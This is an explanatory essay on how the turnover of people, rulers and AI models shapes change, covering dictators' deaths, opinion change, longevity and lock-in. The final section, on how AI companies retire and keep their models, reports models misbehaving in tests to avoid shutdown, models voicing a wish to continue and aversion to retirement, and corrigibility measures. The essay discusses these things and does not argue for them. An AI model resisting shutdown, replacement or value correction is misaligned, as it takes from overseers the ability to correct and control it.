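In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Treisman reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying a longer period and taking account of national income. He used data on rulers since 1875 and a standard index of democracy that runs from -10 to 10. His leading example is Spain under Francisco Franco, where income per person quadrupled between 1939 and Franco's death in 1975 while the country remained a dictatorship. In the decade after his death, Spain's score rose by 17 points.

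Treisman listed 21 dictators under whom income per person rose above $6,000. Most of them left their country no more democratic than they found it. Within ten years of their departure, 16 of the 21 countries had become more democratic. The average gain across all 21 was 8.1 points, compared with 1.1 points for non-democracies in general.

Many of these dictators lost power in revolts or wars, which might themselves have brought democracy, so Treisman also examined 100 cases in which a dictator died of natural causes. He rescaled the index to run from 0 to 1 and measured the change over the next ten years. Countries with incomes of $10,000 per person gained 0.19 more than countries with incomes of $1,000, which is nearly 4 points on the original scale. In ten-year periods when no ruler left, income made no difference.

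In poor countries one dictator usually follows another, which is consistent with Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's figures. Most of the remaining difference between their findings and Treisman's comes from the time spans and outcomes they measured. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz asked whether the regime had fallen after one year and after five. Treisman measured movement towards democracy over a decade, and that movement can begin while the same group is still in power.

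Treisman's explanation is that a society keeps changing while its ruler does not. As a country grows richer, more of its possible future leaders have been to university and hold liberal values, but none of them can take over until the post is vacant. The ruler's death then allows a change that has been building up for decades. This is the only case among rulers in which turnover has a predictable direction, because, as in the replacement formula, the newcomers are drawn from people who have learned something different.

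Ageing is only part of why old dictators resist reform. Reformers tend to lose the fairer elections they introduce, or to fall in coups, so the dictators who last are the ones who never wanted change. Treisman found that rulers who would go on to serve 17 years or more did not respond to their country's development even in their first year. In non-democracies, 58 percent of rulers in their first year have a university degree, compared with 36 percent of those in their thirtieth. But rulers who did reform made most of their reforms in their first year, so something about holding office makes them more cautious too, though Treisman called this part of the evidence "hardly definitive". In a 2020 review, Treisman listed a change of leader among the events that can set off reform, along with economic crises and military defeats.

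### Telling a change of mind from a change of people

A population's average opinion can shift through cohort replacement or through what Ryder called social mutation, when individuals change their minds. Ordinary opinion polls cannot easily separate the two because they ask different people each time. If old people are more religious than young ones, they may have become more religious as they aged, or they may have grown up in a more religious time. Vaisey (2023) describes the underlying difficulty in the lecture slides *Cohorts and Cultural Change*. Researchers want to estimate the effects of age, current events and birth cohort, but a person's age is the year of the survey minus the year of birth. With only two independent quantities, no calculation can separate the three effects unless the researcher assumes something about one of them.

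Panel data, which come from interviewing the same people repeatedly, show directly whether a person gives a new answer. They don't show whether the new answer will last, since people misread questions, answer carelessly or have a bad day. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, found a way to tell lasting change from noise with three interviews. They compared two accounts of how a person arrives at an answer y at time t:

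Active updating: y(t) = y(t-1) + v(t)

Settled dispositions: y(t) = U + v(t)

Here v(t) is whatever influences the person at that moment. Under active updating, the influence becomes part of the person's opinion and carries over to the next interview. Under settled dispositions, each person has a fixed tendency U and returns to it. The two accounts make different predictions about the third interview. If people update, the second answer is the best guide to the third, and the first adds nothing. If people have settled dispositions, the first and second answers are equally good guides, because each is one noisy reading of U. Kiley and Vaisey fitted an equation that allows for both:

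E[y(3)] = α + φβ y(2) + (1 - φ)β y(1)

β measures how well earlier answers predict the third one. φ is the weight on the more recent answer, which should be 0.5 if dispositions are settled and should approach 1 if people update.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using panels of people interviewed three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They found no sign of updating on 75 of the questions. φ was between 0.5 and 0.6 on most questions.

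One question asked whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer at the second interview. If these changes had all been noise or passing moods, about half, or 129 people, would have repeated the new answer at the third. Instead, 147 did. The 18 extra people, less than 1 percent of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change. Most of the 183 questions showed lasting change in under 1 percent of people, and none showed it in more than 5 percent.

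The largest φ was for confidence in the leaders of the executive branch, in the panel during which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush as president. People were judging a different president, so their new answers hardly count as a change of mind.

Younger people changed more on some questions. For example, Kiley and Vaisey found no updating after age 30 on whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. This is close to Mannheim's view that early impressions harden. But among the questions that showed some lasting change, most had no consistent difference by age, and older people changed more on eight.

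Generational replacement changes opinion slowly, even when generations are far apart. Suppose adult life lasts 60 years and the oldest always die first. Then about 3.3 percent of adults are new every two years. If the newcomers are 30 percentage points more likely to hold a view than the people who die, the share of adults who hold it rises by about one point in that time. But people also change their minds slowly, and changes in opposite directions cancel, so replacement can account for most of a trend over several decades.

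The method can miss change. Random errors in answering push φ towards 0.5, which makes people look more settled than they are. If a whole population moved the same way at once, the change would appear in α, not φ. Four years is also a short part of an adult life. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six long-running panels, contrasts results like Kiley and Vaisey's with growing evidence that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers testing whether people change at all, and argues that they should also measure how much of the difference between people comes from changes in adulthood. It still describes most attitudes as having low rates of lasting change in adult life.

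### Fiction, marijuana and same-sex marriage

Literary style has no right answer, so fiction is a case of generational replacement with no error to correct. Historians of literature usually explain new styles as responses to recent books and events, which would affect writers of all ages. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, tested this on 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999, using each book's year of publication and its author's year of birth. The author's year of birth better explained 54.7 percent of the variance that time explains, and the year of publication better explained the rest. Authors changed their writing during their careers, but much more slowly as they aged.

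American opinion on same-sex relations is the best-known exception. Downey's *Sexual morality* shows that the share of Americans who consider them wrong barely changed between 1972 and 1990, then fell by almost 50 percentage points in 30 years. *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*, from The Society Pages, reports Pew Research Center data showing that support for same-sex marriage rose from 34 percent in 2003 to 49 percent in 2013.

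Replacement cannot be the main cause of the rise in the Pew figures. If adult life lasts 60 years, about a sixth of adults are new after ten years, so replacement alone could add 15 points only if newcomers were 90 points more favourable than the people who had died. A gap of 40 points, which is already very large, would add fewer than 7 of the 15. Most of the rise must therefore have come from people who changed their minds.

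Survey analysts reach the same conclusion. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), which covers 13,483 adults interviewed in 1988 and between 2004 and 2018, attributes the increase mainly to changes over time that affected people of all ages. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, review earlier research in which change within cohorts mattered much more than the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones, whatever people's age, sex, education or religion.

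In their own analysis, Kranjac and Wagmiller used a standard method that fits opinion to survey year and the respondent's birth year. They estimated the change within cohorts by multiplying the survey-year coefficient by the number of years elapsed, and the change due to cohort replacement by multiplying the birth-year coefficient by the rise in the population's average birth year. The method does not treat age as a separate cause, so it counts any effect of growing older as change within cohorts.

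Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest three reasons why so many adults changed their minds. Public debate moved from religious morality to civil rights, more people came to know friends or relatives who were openly gay, and some states made same-sex marriage legal. Kiley and Vaisey also found people updating their views on all six questions about gay rights, while leading politicians were changing their positions.

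Views on legalising marijuana also shifted considerably in these years, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating and concluded that cohort replacement accounted for most of the change. Public argument may explain some of the difference. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* reports the pattern its title describes in data from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. It also finds that attitudes to homosexuality changed more consistently across countries than any others it examined. People who can discuss a subject openly have a way to revise their views, so opinion can change while they are still alive.

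Surveys cannot show that a change in moral opinion corrected an error, because that depends on which opinion is right. But they do show that generational replacement can remove views that adults hold too firmly to revise and that their children do not adopt. Assuming adult lives of 60 years, about 30 percent of American adults were replaced between 1972 and 1990, yet opposition to same-sex relations did not change. Either the new adults had mostly learned the old view, or, as Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest, people became less accepting as they aged, which hid the difference between generations.

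Views survive any amount of generational turnover if each new cohort learns them. Downey reports that nearly all Americans consider extramarital sex wrong, and that this share has barely changed in more than 50 years. In that time, more than four-fifths of the adults who held the view at the start died and younger people took their place.

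## Arguments about much longer lives and rulers who never die

The evidence on scientists, rulers and generations comes from people who die at the usual ages. Investors are now paying for research that might raise those ages. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has put 180 million dollars into Retro Biosciences, a company that hopes to add ten healthy years to human life. If such research went much further, turnover would slow in every institution, and a ruler might never need a successor. These arguments usually concern ageless people, who would not die of old age but could still die from an accident, an illness or an assassination.

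### Succession as the weak point of dictatorships

In his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that governments that try to remake human nature by force killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and could have stayed in power with a small fraction of this brutality. He thought the best thing about them was that the main ones did not last long. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. In highlights from the draft, posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether the regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world had been lucky.

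Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime survives its founders only if their successors are equally committed. The regime could protect future leaders from foreign ideas, but a closed country falls dangerously behind its rivals. If it lets them learn from abroad, they may lose their faith. Caplan therefore saw great danger in any technology that helped solve the problem of succession, and in movement towards world government, since a world state would have no rivals to fall behind. A treatment that stopped ageing would remove the need for a successor.

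The evidence on rulers' deaths gives this argument only limited support, because most regimes survive the natural death of their ruler and economic growth is as likely to fall as to rise afterwards. But Caplan's narrower claim is about how regimes treat people, which changed in the Soviet Union and China even though both regimes survived. In a later comment on Econlib, he explained why successors might be milder. Revolutions select for "bloodthirsty risk-taking true believers", so the prospects are bleak until the whole founding generation has died. If the first ruler is extreme, the next will probably be more ordinary, even if nobody has learned anything.

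This is only a tendency. Caplan himself called China "amazingly lucky" to get Deng Xiaoping instead of a second Maoist fanatic, and North Korea has passed power from father to son twice since 1994 without softening as China did.

### Would Stalin still be in power?

Stalin had a research programme to extend his own life. Caplan estimated an 80 percent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if it had succeeded. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University, disagreed in an interview released by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2018).

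Sandberg used a database of political leaders to estimate how a ruler's age affects the yearly risk of losing power, then removed the effect of ageing. Without it, authoritarian rulers would last only about four years longer on average than the 12 or so they last now. The risk is high for a new ruler, falls as the ruler gets rid of competitors, and later rises slowly, partly because of age. Few dictators die peacefully at home. Most of those who fall are brought down by the people around them, who would be just as dangerous to an ageless ruler.

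The two estimates are very far apart. If an ageless dictator lasts 16 years on average and the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving the 65 years from Stalin's death to 2018 is

e^(-65/16) = 1.7 percent

To reach 80 percent, the yearly risk of losing power would have to be about 0.34 percent instead of about 6 percent. Stalin's risk in 1953 was certainly lower than average, since he had been in power for decades and had killed most of his rivals. But even at 0.34 percent a year, half of such rulers would lose power within about 200 years.

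Averages are also a poor guide to the worst cases. Suppose that 2 percent of dictators could stay in power indefinitely if they did not age. Among 100 ageless dictators, the chance of at least one such ruler would be 1 - 0.98^100, or 87 percent. Sandberg's database could not identify these rulers, because old age has always removed them within a few decades. The data therefore suggest that an ageless dictator who ruled for centuries would be unusual, but they don't show how unusual.

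### Gyngell on a less adaptable population

In an article for The Conversation, the bioethicist Chris Gyngell and a co-author consider whole populations rather than rulers, and reject several common objections to longer lives. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that an immortal would eventually run out of projects that gave a reason to go on living. Gyngell and his co-author reply that people's interests change with experience and that some desires may return as memories fade. To the objection that only the rich would benefit, they answer that preventing life-extending treatment would make the rich worse off without helping anyone else, and that its price would probably fall.

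They do accept one objection, which applies to extreme life extension. If people lived much longer, they argue, societies would have to reduce births to avoid overpopulation, and generations would replace one another much more slowly, making the population less adaptable. This could leave it more vulnerable to extinction, harm individual wellbeing and hold back moral progress. Even if old scientists kept sharp minds, confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs, could slow the acceptance of new theories. People whose moral views formed more than 100 years earlier could still hold powerful positions. Past societies accepted slavery and made homosexuality illegal, and present ones are probably making mistakes they can't yet see.

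The step about births is unnecessary. In a population of steady size in which everyone lives L years, a share 1/L of the people are new each year. That is 1.25 percent if L is 80, about 0.6 percent if it is 160 and 0.1 percent if it is 1,000. If births stayed constant while lives doubled, the population would eventually double, and newcomers would still be half as large a share of it. (The same arithmetic shows that ten extra years would make a population only about an eighth larger, which is hardly the radical increase that the article expects from modest gains.)

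The number of newcomers depends on births. If fresh ideas come from having enough new people, a larger, longer-lived population with constant births loses nothing. But if those ideas depend on newcomers winning votes and senior posts, newcomers' smaller share of the population is a loss, and doubling the length of careers doubles the time a change takes.

Attitudes to homosexuality are an awkward example for Gyngell's moral argument, because most of the change in American opinion on same-sex marriage came from people changing their minds. But data from the World Values Survey suggest that opinions on subjects people find hard to discuss change more through younger generations replacing older ones. Longer lives would delay those changes much more than others, and it is hard to know in advance which errors would take longer to correct.

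Some effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money, expect each generation to have better values than the last, because young people can examine their elders' views with less attachment, even if the elders know more. Effective altruists have argued over whether this is a reason not to fund research on ageing. A cure for ageing would not stop belief perseverance, the habit of keeping a belief after the evidence for it has gone.

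Others doubt that the trend is progress. People judge the past by their present values, so any series of changes that led to those values will look like improvement. Communists and supporters of alcohol prohibition also expected later generations to agree with them. On this view, values can get worse in many more ways than they can get better, and there is no reason to treat death as a reliable way to improve them. The usual reply, which opinion surveys can't confirm or refute, is that each way of getting better is more likely than each way of getting worse, as long as argument and reflection have some influence on what people believe.

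### Lock-in without a living ruler

Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions are very difficult or impossible to change. Lock-in need not be bad, since a permanent end to slavery would also qualify. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the most detailed case that it could happen in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argued that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and human lifespans would no longer limit how long it could do so.

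Their argument begins with storage. People pass on goals imperfectly, but computers can keep an exact copy by storing it several times and correcting any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy of one binary digit has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong by the next check. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail, which has the probability

3e² - 2e³, where e = 0.001

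or about three in a million. With seven copies it is about one in 30 billion. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, so they have to be in different places and no single attacker can be able to reach them all.

A perfectly preserved text can still be ambiguous, as disputes over old constitutions show. Finnveden and colleagues suggested preserving a mind that could interpret it, such as an AI system that understands what the founders intended or a detailed computer simulation of a founder's brain. A dead dictator could in effect keep giving rulings through such a mind. If the institution restarted the stored mind from its original state for each question, the mind would not drift as a living ruler does.

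The institution also needs officials to carry out its goals. If these were AI systems, each replacement could be a copy with the same goals, and the copies could check one another for signs of change. Newcomers in the replacement formula would then always hold the existing view, so turnover would not change it. Caplan's dilemma would also disappear, because the regime could let its AI officials study foreign ideas and then test whether their goals had changed.

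Finnveden and colleagues claimed only that this would be technically feasible with enough investment. The institution would last until some outside force stopped it or its own values led it to stop. To be safe from rivals, it would need the agreement of a large majority of the world's economic and military powers. An alien civilisation or a natural disaster too large for its defences could still destroy it. If its builders failed to give the AI systems the intended goals, the institution would preserve something else.

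*Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024) applies the idea to dictatorships. External competition, internal resistance and succession have limited how long totalitarian regimes last. AI could weaken all three limits. It could give a regime military and economic advantages, watch for dissent, and store the regime's ideology and objectives in a system that persists after the leader's death, so keeping rulers mortal would offer little protection against such a regime.

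### Whether long-lived institutions decay anyway

Many people doubt that any institution could stay the same for so long. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that this century may be the most important in history, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Others point out that companies and governments tend to become slower and more rigid with age, even though they have no bodies to wear out. They accumulate rules, commitments and people with something to lose from change. A world government might decline in the same way, with no competitor to replace it.

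Dictatorships can also fail because repression and bad decisions reinforce each other, according to the theory of "degenerate autocracy" in Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*. Repression makes losing power more dangerous for the ruler, who then prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones, until nobody is left who can prevent a disastrous mistake. Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait are examples. An ageless ruler would have more time to make such a mistake.

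These objections are strong against institutions staffed by people but weaker against the one Finnveden and colleagues describe, for two reasons. Other countries defeated Hitler and Hussein, and a world state would face no other countries. Mao's Great Leap Forward, another of Sonin's examples, killed tens of millions of people and left the regime in place, so decay may cause great harm without ending a regime.

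The other reason is that an institution can keep its goals fixed while it continues to revise its beliefs. March's simulated organisation without turnover failed in a changing world because it had stopped learning. An AI system that kept observing the world would not have this problem, but nobody knows how to guarantee that its goals would stay the same as it learned. The institution would change if those goals could drift, and otherwise it would keep pursuing any mistaken goals its founders had set, even though its information was up to date.

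### Nostalgebraist and McKenzie on controlling posterity

In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist argued that fear of AI destroying humanity grew out of "anti-deathist" transhumanism, the hope of using technology to abolish death. In this account, earlier generations accepted that they would die and that the human race would keep changing in ways they could neither imagine nor control, but people who expect never to die don't have to accept this. Nostalgebraist accused them of wanting to "strangle posterity" and "freeze time in place".

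McKenzie (2024), in *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible*, replied that the charge gets the facts wrong. Many people in the past believed in an afterlife, so they did not expect death to be the end. Future people are unlikely to be wholly alien to those now alive, just as Benjamin Franklin and Francis Bacon still seem familiar to modern readers. Culture also changes within people's lifetimes, as it did over civil rights, gay marriage and the environment. Human children differ fundamentally from AI systems, so accepting that one's children will inherit the world does not commit anyone to letting AI replace humanity.

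The point about the afterlife doesn't answer nostalgebraist's argument, which was about control of this world. A believer who expects heaven still leaves the earth to other people. The point about culture is much stronger, but McKenzie goes too far in suggesting that death and cultural change might be almost independent, because Kiley and Vaisey found that adults seldom change their opinions permanently on most subjects.

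McKenzie's title is nevertheless right. Someone can want to live for centuries and also want the young to have power, or welcome values different from their own. But whether longer lives strangle posterity depends on whether the old are allowed to keep their posts, money and votes. If they are, the young will have to wait, however open-minded the old are.

### Substitutes for death

Sandberg thought longer lives would be a bigger problem for universities than for countries, because a professor who never aged would keep getting better at academic intrigue. He proposed term limits, perhaps a rule that nobody may hold the same job for more than a century.

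Politics offers some evidence that rules can do this. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reported in 2025 that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average age of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Nyrup argues that democratic institutions keep the average steady by replacing leaders regularly. Better medicine may have helped dictators grow old in office, but democratic leaders had access to it too.

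Term limits have two weaknesses as a substitute for death. The rulers who most need them are the ones most able to ignore them, and a ruler who does step down can keep real power, as Nazarbayev did in Kazakhstan. Term limits also don't apply to a star scientist, who can discourage outsiders without holding any official position. Jefferson's remedy, laws that expire automatically, deals with the rules that officials leave behind, but someone still has to enforce it.

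The other weakness of term limits is that, in a population where most people are 300 years old, the next president will probably be about 300 as well. A term limit ends one person's hold on power, which may be enough to allow the kind of delayed reform Treisman describes. But it does not bring in people who learned from different evidence, as the death of a whole cohort does.

For that reason, some defenders of longer lives hope instead that people who live longer would be more open to new ideas. Old people's resistance to new ideas may come partly from brain damage, which a treatment that reversed ageing might also reverse. People with more years ahead of them also have more to gain from trying something new, because they have longer to use what they find. Someone with 500 years left has a much better reason to learn a new field than an 85-year-old does.

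The comparison with old companies suggests that damage only partly explains why people resist change, since they also do so to protect a reputation or a position. Lin and colleagues' generalists are the best available evidence for Mannheim's immortals with elastic minds, but they entered new fields by choice.

### Weighing the lives

Delaying treatments for ageing would do harm that is easy to overlook in arguments about stagnation. *Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators*, published by the longevity news site Lifespan.io, describes a country with an evil dictator in a world where everyone is born with a slow and always fatal disease. Readers have to decide whether they would block a cure to make sure that the dictator dies. Most people would not, and the description of the disease also fits ageing.

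The example is persuasive about one dictator in one country, but lock-in would affect far more people. Suppose that ageing kills 40 million people a year and that a century's delay would cost 4 billion lives. If the delay lowers the chance of lock-in by r, and lock-in would ruin H lives, the delay is worthwhile only if

r × H > 4 billion

If r is 1 percentage point, H must exceed 400 billion, which is about 10 billion people at a time living 80-year lives for 3,200 years. If r is 0.01 percentage points, H must exceed 40 trillion. In a highly simplified calculation, 80,000 Hours puts the total risk of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, and longer lives would account for only part of that. The case for delay therefore depends on a lock-in that lasts many thousands of years and on counting people in the distant future as much as those dying now.

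Delaying the treatment also helps only if something improves in the meantime. If dictators are as well entrenched in 2126 as they are today, the treatment will bring the same danger, and 4 billion people will have died before it arrives. The danger may even be greater if AI has by then made a living ruler unnecessary. However, a society that has always had natural turnover might need time to build term limits and other rules that work.

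Treatments will probably arrive gradually, adding a year or a few years at a time, which would give people a chance to see which institutions were stagnating before lives became very long. Longer lives are more likely to slow the correction of ordinary mistakes in science and morals than to produce a permanent dictatorship, and the slower correction could do great harm if the mistake were as terrible as slavery. But societies can reduce that harm without waiting for anyone to die, by persuading people or taking away their power.

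## How AI companies retire and keep their models, 2023 to 2026

AI models do not age, so each one stays in service until its maker withdraws it. Anthropic has typically retired its Claude models after about 14 months. A 40-year scientific career is about 34 times as long.

### What ends when a model retires

A language model is a large file of weights, and it can answer requests only while that file is loaded on specialised chips. A company can therefore retire a model in stages. It may remove the model from its own app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, but keep it in its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests. It may later remove the model from the API too. Unless the company deletes the weights, it can load the file again and have exactly the same model. If it has published the weights, it cannot retire the model for everyone, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

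Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's list of current and retired models, uses "deprecated" for a model that still works but has a replacement and will be retired. Once a model is retired, requests to it fail. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and in 2026 it rarely gave more than 62. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they host, so a model may remain available there for longer.

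OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice of six months for most models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. When OpenAI shuts a model down, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions that customers have made by training it further on their own data. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated machines and continue using a model after its shutdown date, so OpenAI must keep at least some old weights, although its retirement policy includes no commitment to keep any.

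The table gives lifespans calculated from the two companies' lists. Each lifespan starts from the version date in the model's technical name, which can be a few weeks before its release, so some figures may be slightly too high.

| Model | Version date | End of API service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (second version) | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 |
| GPT-4o (first version) | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 |
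| o1 | December 2024 | October 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |

Models can disappear from apps much sooner than from APIs. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its version date. OpenAI plans to keep it in the API until April 2027.

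With lifespans this short, anything that new models learn better or worse than their predecessors can spread very quickly through a company's whole range of models.

### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. Sam Altman promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

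The dispute was partly about whether users' attachment to GPT-4o was a reason to keep it. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, one critic argued that the campaign to save the model was evidence of a fault, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* (2026) reports that more than 20,000 people signed petitions to keep GPT-4o. Users called it a friend and a lifesaver, while doctors linked it to psychotic episodes, and OpenAI admitted it had failed to control the model's harmful effects.

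In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026*, a short summary of the announcement, puts the model's share of daily traffic at 0.1 percent. If a similar share of users depended on it, that would be 100,000 people for every 100 million ChatGPT users.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o only from the app, although The Decoder describes this as the end of the model "for good". Four days later, OpenAI shut down the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The first version of GPT-4o stayed in the API until October, and OpenAI plans to shut down the last two on 14 January 2027. It announced that date only three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months.

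### Anthropic's promises and Claude Opus 3

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of any model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons to worry about retiring models. Retirement poses a safety risk, since some models have misbehaved in tests to avoid shutdown or replacement. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers lose the chance to compare old models with new ones. Models might also have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls its most speculative reason.

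Anthropic also committed to interviewing each model before retiring it, recording any preferences about how later models are developed, and storing the transcript with the weights. It did not promise to act on these preferences. A trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 produced mostly neutral answers about retirement, along with requests for a standard interview procedure and more support for users who would miss a model. Anthropic then wrote a procedure and published a support page.

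Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process. It remains available to all paying users of Anthropic's app, and by request through the API. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic chose this model because users and researchers were fond of it, and because it was the company's best-aligned model (the one whose behaviour best matched what its makers intended) when released in March 2024. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

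In the interviews, Opus 3 produced the sentence "I'm at peace with my own retirement" and expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. Staff were to post a weekly essay by the model for at least three months, reviewing each one but not editing it. Because the blog was the interviewers' idea, it is hard to tell the model's preference from their influence. Anthropic acknowledges that the answers can depend on the context and on whether the model trusts the interview to be genuine.

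According to The Decoder, critics say that newsletters and statements about a model's wellbeing encourage vulnerable people to believe that chatbots are conscious, and that Anthropic benefits from the publicity. This is a serious objection to the essays, but a weak one to keeping the weights, because nobody outside the company sees them.

### The shutdowns of October 2026

On 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end API access to several older models on 23 October. These included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the first version of GPT-4o, o1 and o4-mini, and customers' fine-tuned versions of some of them. OpenAI said it was doing this to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. By November it had removed all of these models from its list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests it had shut them down on schedule.

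OpenAI recommended a version of GPT-5.6 as the replacement for most of the models on that list. Software that had relied on about ten different models would therefore move to a few closely related ones. Some of the old models probably made different mistakes, and a customer who checked one against another would lose that way of catching errors.

### What it costs to keep a model

Storing a model is cheap. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But serving it to the public is expensive, because its weights must stay loaded on chips that could be running a newer model. Anthropic estimates that the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to their number.

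Each model also needs spare capacity for busy periods. If nine models have equal traffic and unrelated busy periods, and each needs 10 spare machines, they need 90 in total. A single model handling all the traffic would need only about 10 × √9, or 30, because the fluctuations would partly cancel out.

Anima Labs, a nonprofit research institute in San Francisco, campaigns for the preservation of AI models. Its founders, Antra Tessera and a researcher who uses the name Janus, argue in *On Deprecations* (2025, revised 2026) that companies should avoid retiring models, and they dispute the cost argument. According to Anima Labs, an old model needs fewer chips as its traffic falls, and most of the remaining cost is software maintenance. It adds that Amazon could keep hosting old models for customers who pay in advance, and that outside groups have offered to help set up a foundation to look after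 them. It also points out that when Anthropic retired the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model was still more popular than many newer ones on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who welcomed Anthropic's promises, also questioned the cost argument. His post *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* points out that OpenAI was offering about 100 models in its API. OpenAI has since shut down dozens of model versions, so it apparently did not find that many worth keeping. These objections suggest that a company could afford to serve a few more old models, as Anthropic does with Opus 3, but they don't show that it could afford to serve all of them.

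### What models answer about their own replacement

The dispute also concerns how retirement affects later models. Anima Labs argues that the relationship between a company and its models extends over many generations, because each new model learns from text about how the company treated earlier ones. If a company retires models for its own convenience, later models may learn that it is an unreliable partner and become harder to align. Anima Labs also argues that training models to accept retirement is no solution, because it might hide a drive for self-preservation without removing it.

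For its project Still Alive, Anima Labs interviewed 14 Claude models about their own retirement, conducting 630 interviews in all. The lab reports that all current Claude models expressed a preference for continuing, even when the interviewers had very different dispositions. On 20 November 2026 Fiora Starlight published a further objection on the lab's behalf, in an unfinished essay that the founders had not reviewed. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight 2026) reports that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to retirement and that newer ones are much less so.

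Starlight distrusts this improvement and suggests that newer models may have adapted psychologically to an unhealthy relationship with the company, in ways that harm them. A simpler explanation is that training has taught them to give calmer answers, whether or not anything else about them has changed. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, makes a similar point in *Claude Opus 5* about Anthropic's own welfare tests, on which Claude Opus 5 seemed better than earlier models at giving the expected answers. Another possibility is that training has changed the attitude itself, as Anthropic intends. The interviews alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

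Anthropic's tests suggest that its models still have some aversion to retirement. *Model Welfare*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which seven Claude models rated how they felt about 18 aspects of their situation. Retirement and having no say in their successors received the lowest ratings. Mythos Preview's answers treated retirement as acceptable if Anthropic archived the weights instead of deleting them, which Anthropic has already promised to do.

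Anima Labs has evidence about what models say in interviews, but its main claim is causal. Testing it would require training otherwise identical models with and without text about how companies retire their models, then comparing their behaviour. Nobody appears to have done this. Anthropic takes the risk seriously enough to change how it retires models and to train them to regard retirement more positively.

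Retirement is also different from a change of values, which a company can make by training an existing model further. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied whether models would accept such changes. They showed models pairs of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and made them choose one from each pair. From these choices they calculated a utility U for each outcome, a number that is higher the more consistently the model prefers it. They then added outcomes in which the model's own preference between two things, o1 and o2, had reversed at some future time. The severity of a reversal is the size of the preference that it would overturn:

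Δ = |U(o1) - U(o2)|

The corrigibility score measures a model's willingness to accept a change of values. It is the correlation between the strength of a preference (Δ) and the utility the model gives to having that preference reversed. Suppose a model slightly prefers a parrot to a cat and strongly prefers peace to war. If it doesn't mind a future in which it prefers cats but strongly dislikes one in which it prefers war, its score will be low, because it most resists changes to its strongest preferences.

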